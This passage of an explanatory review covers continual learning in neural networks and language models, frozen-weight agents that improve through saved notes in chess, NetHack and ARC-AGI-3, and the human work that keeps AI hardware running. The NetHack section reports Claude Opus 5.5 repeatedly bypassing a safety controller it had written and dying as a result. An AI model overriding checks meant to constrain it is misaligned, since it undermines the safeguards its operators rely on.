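For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 currently contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. Every so often, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's output, because the old unit contributed little and the new one contributes nothing until it has learned something. A new unit would otherwise have the lowest score and be reset immediately, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced only one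 of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates.

With this change, the image networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran, and the ant lost little or none of its ability to adapt. Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is not inherent in artificial neural networks. They also claim that gradient descent (ordinary training, which reduces the loss in small steps) needs a continuing source of randomness. Their own results make the second claim less certain, because penalizing large weights without adding randomness kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, although this worked less well on the shuffled digits and the ant.

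### Later work on loss of plasticity

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that loss of plasticity disappeared in several small tasks when they stored past examples and processed them with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They did not have to reset any units or change the training algorithm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, which is unrealistic, and that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually. That seems plausible, but Dohare and colleagues also saw a decline in a small test where the inputs changed slowly.

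In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally did no better than the standard algorithm in simulated robot tasks. The experimenters concluded that the robots' main difficulty was retaining what they had learned. Their standard algorithm differed from the one used for the ant. It learns from a store of past experience, and this replay may already have been protecting its plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, offers a more mathematical explanation of why networks stop learning. Just before a network fails on a new task, the loss has become almost flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

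Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the best evidence about language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

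Practice with other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The models ranged from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, with 5 million and 12 million weights, and after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens, in a model with 83 million. Across these sizes, doubling the number of weights delayed the decline by less than a factor of two, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that scale alone will prevent it. They also found a decline when the languages were mixed together throughout, which suggests that long training can be harmful even without abrupt changes.

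This matters for the learning claim, but the curve may not hold for commercial models. The Qwen model in the next experiment has about 8 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as the largest model in this one, and commercial models can be far larger. If the trend continued, the decline might begin only after a model had trained on more text than anyone would use, though a model that kept learning for decades could still reach that point.

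### Eight methods on the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July, compares eight ways of updating a language model. Most of the tests use Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. The methods fall into four groups:

- Prompt-based methods leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of advice.
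- SFT trains the model on correct answers. SDFT does too, but also pulls the model towards the answers it would have given before the current stage, a form of distillation (training one model to imitate another).
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers and training favours the better ones. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers from the model itself.
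- Context compression stores material in a compact form. Cartridges learns a small add-on and freezes the original weights. In-place TTT changes some weights while the model reads an input and resets them afterwards.

One test gave the model three unrelated tasks in order: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering biology questions. Each task had 500 training examples. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished all three tasks at or above the model's original scores. Context compression helped little.

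Another test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A model that learns continually should replace the outdated facts and leave the rest alone. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the last of three stages, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also had the advantage of selecting prompts using a validation set of changed facts. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 1.6 points on average over the unmodified model and did not harm the unchanged facts in this way.

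Most of the damage in the SDFT figure came from the data, so the figure is weaker evidence than it appears that updating one belief corrupts others. Many of the Wikipedia edits only changed formatting or reordered lists and contained no new fact to learn. In an appendix, the experimenters removed such edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then left the unchanged facts intact, but neither it nor SFT learned the new ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the final stage, while the unmodified model scored 0.17 in SDPO's comparison. These results better support the conclusion that the methods barely replaced outdated facts.

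The third test was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. This is nearly impossible to do well, and the unmodified model was right about half the time. The model then trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. With GRPO it got worse, presumably because bad reasoning was often rewarded when it led to a lucky guess. With SDFT its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But the reports end in 2020, so the last test on a future year would have covered only the 50 test reports from 2020. Getting 62% of those right means 31 correct answers, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

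| Method | Three unrelated tasks | Changed facts | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA and ACE | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next stage | Largest gains, with harm to unchanged facts | Poor on future years |
| SFT | At least one task ended below its original score | No gain in the cleaned test | Near chance |
| SDFT | All three ended at or above their original scores | No gain in the cleaned test | About 62% on future years |
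| GRPO | At least one task ended below its original score | Small gain, with unchanged facts intact | Got worse |
| SDPO | Finance and biology ended above their original scores | Small gain in the cleaned test | Held up on future years |
| Cartridges and In-place TTT | Little or no gain | Little change | Cartridges 55–58%; In-place TTT averaged 47% |

In another test, agents carried out chains of steps in web applications such as Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. Before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the 8-billion-weight model never completed a chain of three steps. Afterwards it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The model was trained to copy successful runs by larger models, so it was not learning from its own experience.

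No method did well on every kind of change, perhaps partly because the training was so brief. The methods that trained the full model made only about 16 updates per stage, and SFT often used a step size one-tenth as large as the others because larger steps made the model collapse. SFT's small effect may therefore be due as much to these settings as to the method itself.

### Twenty facts, one after another

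*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports the 20-fact experiment mentioned earlier in connection with in-context learning. The facts were invented, so the model could not already know them. One was that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model had to both recite this fact and use it, for instance to work out whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

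When the model was trained on each fact with one sentence repeated in two formats, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the 20th. When it was trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were about 3% and 37%. Distillation, which had protected old tasks well in the July comparison, scored 13% to 31%, worse than direct training on the varied examples.

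O'Neill and colleagues then tested different ways of teaching one fact and the ten that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised the model's memory of the first by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference. They did not control for the fact that repeating one sentence changed the weights more than using varied examples did, so the benefit may come partly from smaller updates rather than from variety itself.

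They also tried to make each new update use different directions in the network from earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between updates but raised accuracy on the harder questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which suggests that keeping updates apart is not always enough to prevent interference.

Some forgotten facts left traces in the model. When a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the log-probability that the original training had added to the sentence. About 69% of its wrong answers contained a fact it had learned later. The old fact may still have been in the weights, with the newer one interfering with its recall. But O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

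More worryingly, the model got worse at unrelated work. After it learned 20 facts from varied examples, its average score on a 100-question test of maths, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. People don't normally become noticeably worse at arithmetic after learning 20 facts about metals.

### Models that help to train themselves

In most of these experiments, people or other models prepared the training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own. The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A program trains the model on that list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar material.

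SEAL raised accuracy on questions about the passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its notes were more useful for training than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Zweiger and colleagues also tested it on simplified ARC puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning and none when it only saw the examples in its context. But the model had only a billion weights, and it made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The experimenters had also selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training.

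SEAL is better evidence that a model can learn how to study than that it can keep what it learns. *STABLE* (2025), which builds on SEAL, notes that SEAL has no safeguard against forgetting, so later edits can overwrite earlier ones. STABLE adds a test that each edit must pass before the model accepts it.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a more radical redesign, treating a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of information. Its system, HOPE, includes a part that learns how to modify itself. HOPE also replaces the usual division between short-term and long-term memory with a continuous range, which might help with the sharp boundary between context window and weights discussed in the previous section. *Nested Learning* reports "promising results" in language modelling, learning new information and continual learning, but these are far from showing that a deployed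 model could learn for years.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of real use. Its agent meets each situation only once, but stores the experience so that it can train on it several times while it continues working. Changing the weights helped more with later situations than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. The experiments used a single adversarial task.

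*In-Cell Learning* also makes progress on the bureaucratic obstacle to learning after release. It proposes a way to change a compressed model's weights in sequence while leaving the released file unchanged, and includes a proof that training cannot leave the permitted range. One of the eight steps in its argument remains open. Even if the method works, an unchanged file may not reassure safety testers if the running model behaves differently from the one they tested.

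### How much to infer from these results

These results can be read as evidence that interference is less serious than researchers long thought, and that a solution may be close. Fairly simple measures counter loss of plasticity in small networks. Much of the apparent damage to unchanged facts disappeared once the experimenters cleaned their data, and better training examples raised the retention of invented facts from almost nothing to nearly half. Cursor keeps retraining its coding model, described earlier, on what its users do, though engineers are in charge and the range of work is narrow. Supporters of this view can reasonably argue that researchers have several partial remedies and have barely begun to combine them in large models.

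On the other reading, tests this small are weak evidence about years of varied experience. A nurse who learned one new thing on each of 220 working days a year would learn 8,800 in a 40-year career, including skills, habits and exceptions as well as facts. Loss of plasticity is especially easy to miss in a short test. Dohare and colleagues note that it may not occur over a small number of tasks, and their ImageNet network sometimes improved over the first few tasks before it declined. A test with three stages or 20 facts could not have detected that pattern.

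The second reading is better supported for now, at least for language models. The results that favour the first come mostly from small networks, or from tests where a method avoided damage partly by learning very little. The fall in general ability after 20 facts is also hard to dismiss as a flaw in the data. But this judgement is about methods in 2026 and gives little support to the stronger claim that machines can never learn as brains do. Dohare and colleagues' networks kept learning through thousands of tasks after a small change to the algorithm, so the failure they found was not a permanent feature of artificial networks.

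A more informative experiment would train a large model for months on varied work, without telling it when the task changed. The experimenters would test its old skills, new learning and general ability throughout, and compare it with an identical copy whose weights stayed frozen and which relied on notes. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much a model loses when its weights are frozen.

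## Tests of learning by models whose weights do not change

Several experiments from 2026 cover half of that comparison. They keep a model's weights frozen, let it store notes or write its own tools, and measure whether it improves with experience. Large improvements would undermine any version of the learning claim that rests only on released models having frozen weights.

### Twenty rounds of chess

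*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. In its main test, eight models played chess against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength.

In each round, a model played 16 training games. It started every game with an empty context window, so all it had from earlier games was a folder of Python programs, strategies and notes that it had written itself. Stockfish at its highest setting graded each of the model's moves. The model then studied the game records and grades, and revised the folder for the next round. If its new files failed to load or run, it could try again, and if every attempt failed, it kept the old folder.

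Each model had 20 chances to revise its folder. Before the first revision and after each one, it played 12 held-out games against opponents of roughly the same strength as in training and 12 against a stronger opponent. It could not study these games, so a better score on them means that its files helped in games it had not seen. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point, and the score is the percentage of the maximum points.

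Against opponents of ordinary strength, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% before any revision to an average of 73.3% over the last five sets of games. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained about as much as Fable 5 but started near zero, so it reached only 36.9%. Several other models barely changed, and a few got worse. Each starting score comes from only 12 games, so one more win would have raised it by about 8 percentage points, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 each gained more than four times that.

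Gains against the stronger opponent were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go on a small board, Fable 5 similarly improved from 20% to 80% against ordinary opponents but only from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, was an exception. Sol improved from 40% to 77.5% against ordinary opponents and from 28.1% to 78.1% against a stronger one.

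### Programs that play in the model's place

At first, GPT-5.6 Sol chose its chess moves itself, and in one game it lost a pawn and then a knight. In a game after the eighteenth revision, a chess engine it had written chose every move and won by checkmate. Fable 5 also wrote an engine and changed it after particular failures. After one game reached the limit of 300 moves, counting both sides, and scored zero, the model made its engine value a draw more highly as the limit approached. In a later held-out game, the engine kept steering towards a draw until Stockfish made a mistake, and the engine then won.

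It is less clear how much of Fable 5's 36-point gain came from learning from its games. A capable model might write a good chess engine without playing any games if it had enough time. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of feedback from that of the extra computation. They suggest giving models the same budget for revision with no feedback, but this comparison has not yet been run.

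There is direct evidence that one of Sol's fixes changed how its engine played. Sol lost a training game after a bad queen move on its third turn, and added that move in that position to a list of moves for its engine to avoid. When the same position came up in a later held-out game, the engine moved a knight instead. Without the entry, it went back to the queen move. The entry is useless in any other position, however.

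### Gain per dollar

Singh and colleagues also measure how efficiently a model learns. What they call agent plasticity is the gain in held-out score for each dollar spent on learning:

plasticity = (score after learning − score before learning) ÷ cost of learning

The cost covers the training games and all revisions, including rejected ones. This is a property of the model together with its files and software, unlike a network's plasticity, which concerns changes in its weights.

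A model that learned quickly and then stopped improving would look less efficient as its costs grew. For their main figure, Singh and colleagues therefore fit a rising curve to the scores and stop counting at the first checkpoint (the stage after a given revision) where the curve has completed 90% of its total rise.

Claude Opus 5.5's results in NetHack, a dungeon game, are an example. Singh and colleagues rescaled the scores so that one point on their scale equals about 63 points in the game. The fitted curve rises by 68.95 rescaled points in total. It first passes 90% of that rise, or 62.06 points, at checkpoint 11, where it has risen by 66.25 points at a cost of $1,072.73. That is about 61.8 points per $1,000. If the calculation had continued until the model had spent twice as much, the result would have been at most about 32 points per $1,000, although the model would not have learned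 any less.

On the three board games combined, Sol had the highest plasticity, at 298 percentage points per $1,000, followed by Opus 5 at 233, Fable 5 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 14. Fable 5 reached the highest level of play, although it improved less per dollar than Sol or Opus 5. Plasticity also depends on what companies charge, so if OpenAI halved its prices, Sol's would double without any change in how it learns.

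### Notes that models ignored or got wrong

Some models wrote useful files and then didn't use them. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the experiment, judge whether a saved file was relevant to each move and whether the player had used it, and they checked claims of use against the computer logs. In chess, when a saved file was relevant, GPT-5.6 Luna moved without using it about 98% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 87%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was between 2% and 6%. But Opus 4.8 improved far less than the other three, so consulting notes is not enough if the notes are poor or the model applies them badly.

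GPT-5.5 kept repeating a mistake it had recorded. From the fifth checkpoint on, its files contained rules against capturing a certain pawn too early. But its program checked a list of prepared opening moves before applying the rules. At the last checkpoint, it captured the pawn again and lost the game.

Luna learned a bad lesson from losing games by running out of the 64 model calls allowed per game. Its final notes included an instruction to play the first move on the list of legal moves without comparing it with others. In one game it followed this instruction throughout, lost a knight on its third move, and later allowed checkmate.

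Bad files can also undo earlier progress. Opus 5 improved substantially at Go, but an error in one of its tools sharply reduced its score at the final checkpoint. For someone relying on the model that day, the effect is much the same as catastrophic forgetting. It differs in that the weights stayed the same and anyone could restore the previous version of the folder.

### Forty rounds of NetHack

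NetHack is more like a long job than chess is. The player guides a character through a dungeon without seeing all of it, finds equipment, fights monsters and decides how much risk to take. Six models played ten new games at each checkpoint and had 40 opportunities to revise their files. Each game could last up to two hours. The models received an expert guide, but no program graded their moves.

| Model | Mean score at the start (checkpoints 0–2) | Mean score at the end (checkpoints 36–40) |
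|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 showed a statistically reliable gain. Sol, which learned most efficiently on the board games, got slightly worse, although the games changed at every checkpoint and some sets may have been harder. In one game, Sol's route planner treated an open door as a wall, because both look like a dash on the text screen. Sol concluded that the level was sealed, turned back and finished with 119 points. In the same game, Opus 5.5's controller also got stuck at the door, but the model got past it with a different command and scored 15,718.

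Opus 5.5 retained a good deal from its early games, but not reliably. In NetHack, praying heals a character who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently, but is otherwise dangerous. The model had written a controller that blocked risky prayers. In an early game it bypassed the controller, prayed and died, then added a rule never to bypass it again. Nine checkpoints later, with 8 of its 94 hit points left, it waited until the controller allowed a prayer, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822. Yet in some later games it bypassed the controller again and died praying.

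Most of its progress came early. It settled on a strategy almost immediately, and after checkpoint 10 it mainly added safeguards against particular failures, while its average score fluctuated between 3,518 and 16,689 without a steady rise. These results don't suggest that another 40 rounds would have made much difference, though a person who played several hundred games of NetHack would probably also improve more slowly after a while.

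Newer models may be better at this kind of learning. Of the three versions of Opus, the oldest hardly improved, the next improved a little and the newest improved a lot. However, Singh and colleagues ran each model through the process only once, Opus 5.5 was already by far the best player before it had written anything, and the other models used earlier versions of the software.

### Games that no one has explained

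Models' training data surely includes a great deal about chess and NetHack. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of François Chollet's puzzle tests, instead uses games made for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar environments.

The player sees a grid and can act on it, but isn't told the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover by experiment that the guards are dangerous. Each game has several levels that share some rules and add others, so the player needs to remember lessons from earlier levels.

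To score well, a player must solve the levels without wasting actions. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. *VISTA* (2026) explains that matching the baseline earns 100% for a level, using fewer actions earns up to 115%, using more earns partial credit, and failing to finish earns nothing. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

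These are some of the scores from 2026 on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, does not publish:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | With the provider's own memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the early difficulty may have come more from perception than from learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, which replace the grids with short strings but follow the original logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five.

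### Same weights, different memory

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current situation, passes on its actions and determines how much of the past it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company's researchers replaced the official harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

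The researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it, a method they call compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found the same kind of effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model choose notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with a second harness that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. With the second harness and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

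The two famous scores are not quite comparable, because Astra used its maximum reasoning effort for the first and a lower setting for the second. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the second. The difference was even larger when the model did little or no reasoning before it acted. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game itself. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Astra had better weights and a better memory.

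Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so more than a third of the available score depended on what it could remember, which makes it hard to say what the model itself scores. The human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the second harness gives the fairer comparison with them. The standard harness tests whether a model can judge what is worth writing down, which matters in a long job whose full record won't fit in any context window. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now reports both scores.

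Astra is already good at taking notes. It invented a compact notation for the games. One line might record the turn, the player's position, and whether the player was carrying anything. When ARC Prize tested it in a third set-up where it could run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. In the maze game it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

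But its notes only had to last for one game. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the original ARC puzzles, points out that "skill acquisition" in them means inferring a rule within a single task, not continual learning. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would likewise show that a model can quickly work out something new, but not that it would still remember it a month later.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. TecStudio doesn't mention which harness ARC Prize used. The score would be a large improvement on the earlier Astra's if both models used the standard harness, but an improvement of only a tenth of a point if both used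 the provider's memory management.

The same article reports user complaints that the new model sometimes paused during long tasks to ask strange questions, or repeated the same steps in a loop. The model scored the same as its predecessor on an index of coding ability. The complaints are only anecdotes, but they are a reason to doubt that mastering short, unfamiliar games makes a model reliable on long tasks.

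### Whether notes count as learning

Claude Fable 5 changed what it did after specific mistakes, and it won more games that it had never studied. But Transformer takes the strict view that learning is, at its core, a model updating its weights, and concludes that Claude can't actually learn from its mistakes and can only consult a record of them.

Fable 5 would be back where it started if someone deleted its files, so someone who holds the strict view could argue that the folder improved and the model did not. But a model would also lose what it had learned if someone restored its old weights, and a person would if an injury destroyed the relevant synapses, so the fact that a system can lose its memory doesn't show that it never learned.

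The more serious objections are about what notes can do. One is that a model has to find a note and act on it at the right moment. Luna's unused files and Opus 5.5's fatal prayers are examples of this problem. People also break their own rules, but a trained habit, such as the way a surgeon holds a scalpel, doesn't have to be looked up.

A second objection is that notes store tacit knowledge poorly, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong. A model could save pictures of past patients, or write a program to classify them, but it would have to work out what to save. Chess is unusually well suited to note-taking because a model can write a program that plays the whole game.

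The third objection seems the strongest. A model's skill at writing and using notes is stored in its frozen weights. GPT-5.5's notes repeatedly included an instruction to load its chess program immediately, but it kept spending its first steps listing and reading files. Writing the instruction down again was unlikely to fix this, but training might. Singh and colleagues suggest training future models to learn better from experience after release.

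But notes also have advantages over changing the weights. People can read, correct and delete them. They also leave the model's other abilities unchanged, whereas the model in the previous section became noticeably worse at unrelated questions after training on 20 invented facts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models without continual learning could still transform the world.

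The results so far only partly support Lambert's prediction. Using notes and tools counts as learning for most purposes, because it can produce lasting improvements in new situations. It works best when a model can express a lesson as a rule or a program and will meet similar situations again. There is much less evidence that it can replace changes in the weights when neither condition holds. The comparison of eight methods in the previous section doesn't settle whether it can, since none of the methods did well on every kind of change.

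### From games to months of work

Games have features that make learning easier than it is in most jobs. A chess model in the main test played 320 training games under the same rules from the same starting position, and an expert program graded every move. A mechanic may see a particular fault once in several years and never find out whether a different repair would have lasted longer. In NetHack, the models got no such grades, and only one of six clearly improved. That might be because the game is harder in other ways, but it fits the idea that much of the improvement in chess came from good feedback.

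The lack of variety in these tests may be a bigger problem than the total amount of experience. Each model played 410 games of NetHack, which at two hours per game could have taken up to 820 hours, or about 20 working weeks, though the actual time was probably much less. Even 820 hours of the same game would include far less variety than 20 weeks in a hospital or a factory, where colleagues leave, equipment changes and old instructions become wrong. ARC Prize similarly says that the games in its own test have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

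Some longer trials outside the laboratory are encouraging. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed, a long adventure game, using only what it saw on the screen. It also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended. However, a win alone doesn't show how much the model learned while playing, or how often it repeated a mistake before succeeding.

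Running a shop would test more of what a job requires. A shopkeeper has to notice when a supplier becomes unreliable, remember which customers pay late, and drop a pricing rule once it no longer makes money. Ajeya Cotra's example of a vending machine that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run at a profit is useful for this reason, though that model was already old by late 2026. Profit or loss alone would not show whether a newer model had learned the business. An observer would also need to check whether it made the same errors less often in its sixth month than in its first, and compare it with a copy that started the sixth month with no notes.

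Transformer also reports a demanding standard from Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. He says a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, figure out what problem it was solving, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this, because the player has to discover the goal. Singh and colleagues test another part, because the model selects what to keep. But their software controlled when each model played and studied, and each model started a new folder for every game. Nobody has shown that one folder still works well after a model fills it with lessons from a hundred kinds of task.

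## What people do to keep AI hardware running

A model that learned perfectly from its notes would still stop if its data centre lost power. Engineers have carefully recorded some of the facts behind the dependence claim, such as how often AI servers fail and how they recover, but nobody has compiled a full account. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI could do without people. Cotra would like a detailed map of what people and machines each do at every stage of AI production. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

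The delays in this table are therefore rough estimates. Each assumes that everyone in one layer stops work while people in the other layers keep working.

| Layer | What people do | What machines already do | When AI would be affected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run control rooms, deliver fuel, repair plants and lines | Balance supply and demand, disconnect faulty lines | Hours to weeks |
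| Cooling and buildings | Fix leaks and pumps, treat water, test generators | Control temperature, switch to backup power | Days to months |
| Servers and networks | Replace parts, trace unusual faults | Detect most faults, restart work on spare servers | Weeks for large training runs, years for most chips |
| Chip factories and suppliers | Maintain and adjust machines, investigate defects | Move wafers, carry out most processing steps | Months for new chips, years for existing computing power |
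| Mines and transport | Dig, drive, load, repair | Drive some lorries and trains | Months to years |

### Electricity, cooling and buildings

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match second by second, so automatic controls adjust the output of power stations much faster than a person could. People in control rooms plan which stations will run, deal with unusual faults and direct repair crews. Other people deliver fuel and maintain the stations.

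In April 2025, automatic protection failed to stop a blackout that spread across Spain and Portugal within seconds. Operators and plant staff restored most of the supply in less than a day, partly by restarting hydroelectric and gas plants and bringing in power from neighbouring countries. Without these workers, data centres there would have had only their backup supplies. Batteries typically last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and many sites store only a day or two of fuel for the generators.

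Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run without staff. Coal plants would soon need someone to move more coal to their boilers, and a storm might bring down a power line at any time. Hydroelectric dams and solar farms need less attention, so a region that relied on them might keep its power for weeks.

Some equipment is slow to replace even when everyone is at work. A utility may wait two to four years for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between power lines and a site. Much of that time passes before the factory starts on the order, so the delay reflects a shortage of factories and skilled workers as well as the difficulty of building a transformer.

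Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If cooling fails in a densely packed hall, the chips can overheat within minutes, and they slow down or switch off to prevent damage. Software controls the pumps and fans, but people have to repair leaking pipes. A large data centre typically employs a few dozen to a few hundred permanent staff to do such work, far fewer than it takes to build one.

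### Servers that fail every day

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and a typical server holds eight of them. In a large training run, thousands of servers have to exchange results at every step, so one faulty part can stop them all. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, it tries to identify the faulty server, replaces it with a spare and restarts from the latest checkpoint.

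*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so Meta's hardware seems to have become more reliable. Newer chips are not always as reliable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, counts 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers with Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day,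 although some of the servers counted had only slowed down.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average (five years divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes). Salpekar and colleagues put the actual interval between failures at this scale at 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took 10 of those minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups, so that the rest could keep training while one group recovered.

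Software is taking over much of the response to these failures. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced hardware where the share of hardware failures resolved without human help rose from 43% in March to 98% in July. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time. When the software could not identify which server was at fault, it removed a whole group of eight, even though usually only one or two were faulty.

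In figures like these, a failure counts as resolved once the software has worked around the broken server and the job is running again, but someone may still have to repair the server. Spares therefore only delay the need for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers, with four spares, and reports hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled one server and nobody had repaired any, the spares would have run out in about a month. Training could then have continued on fewer servers, but more slowly.

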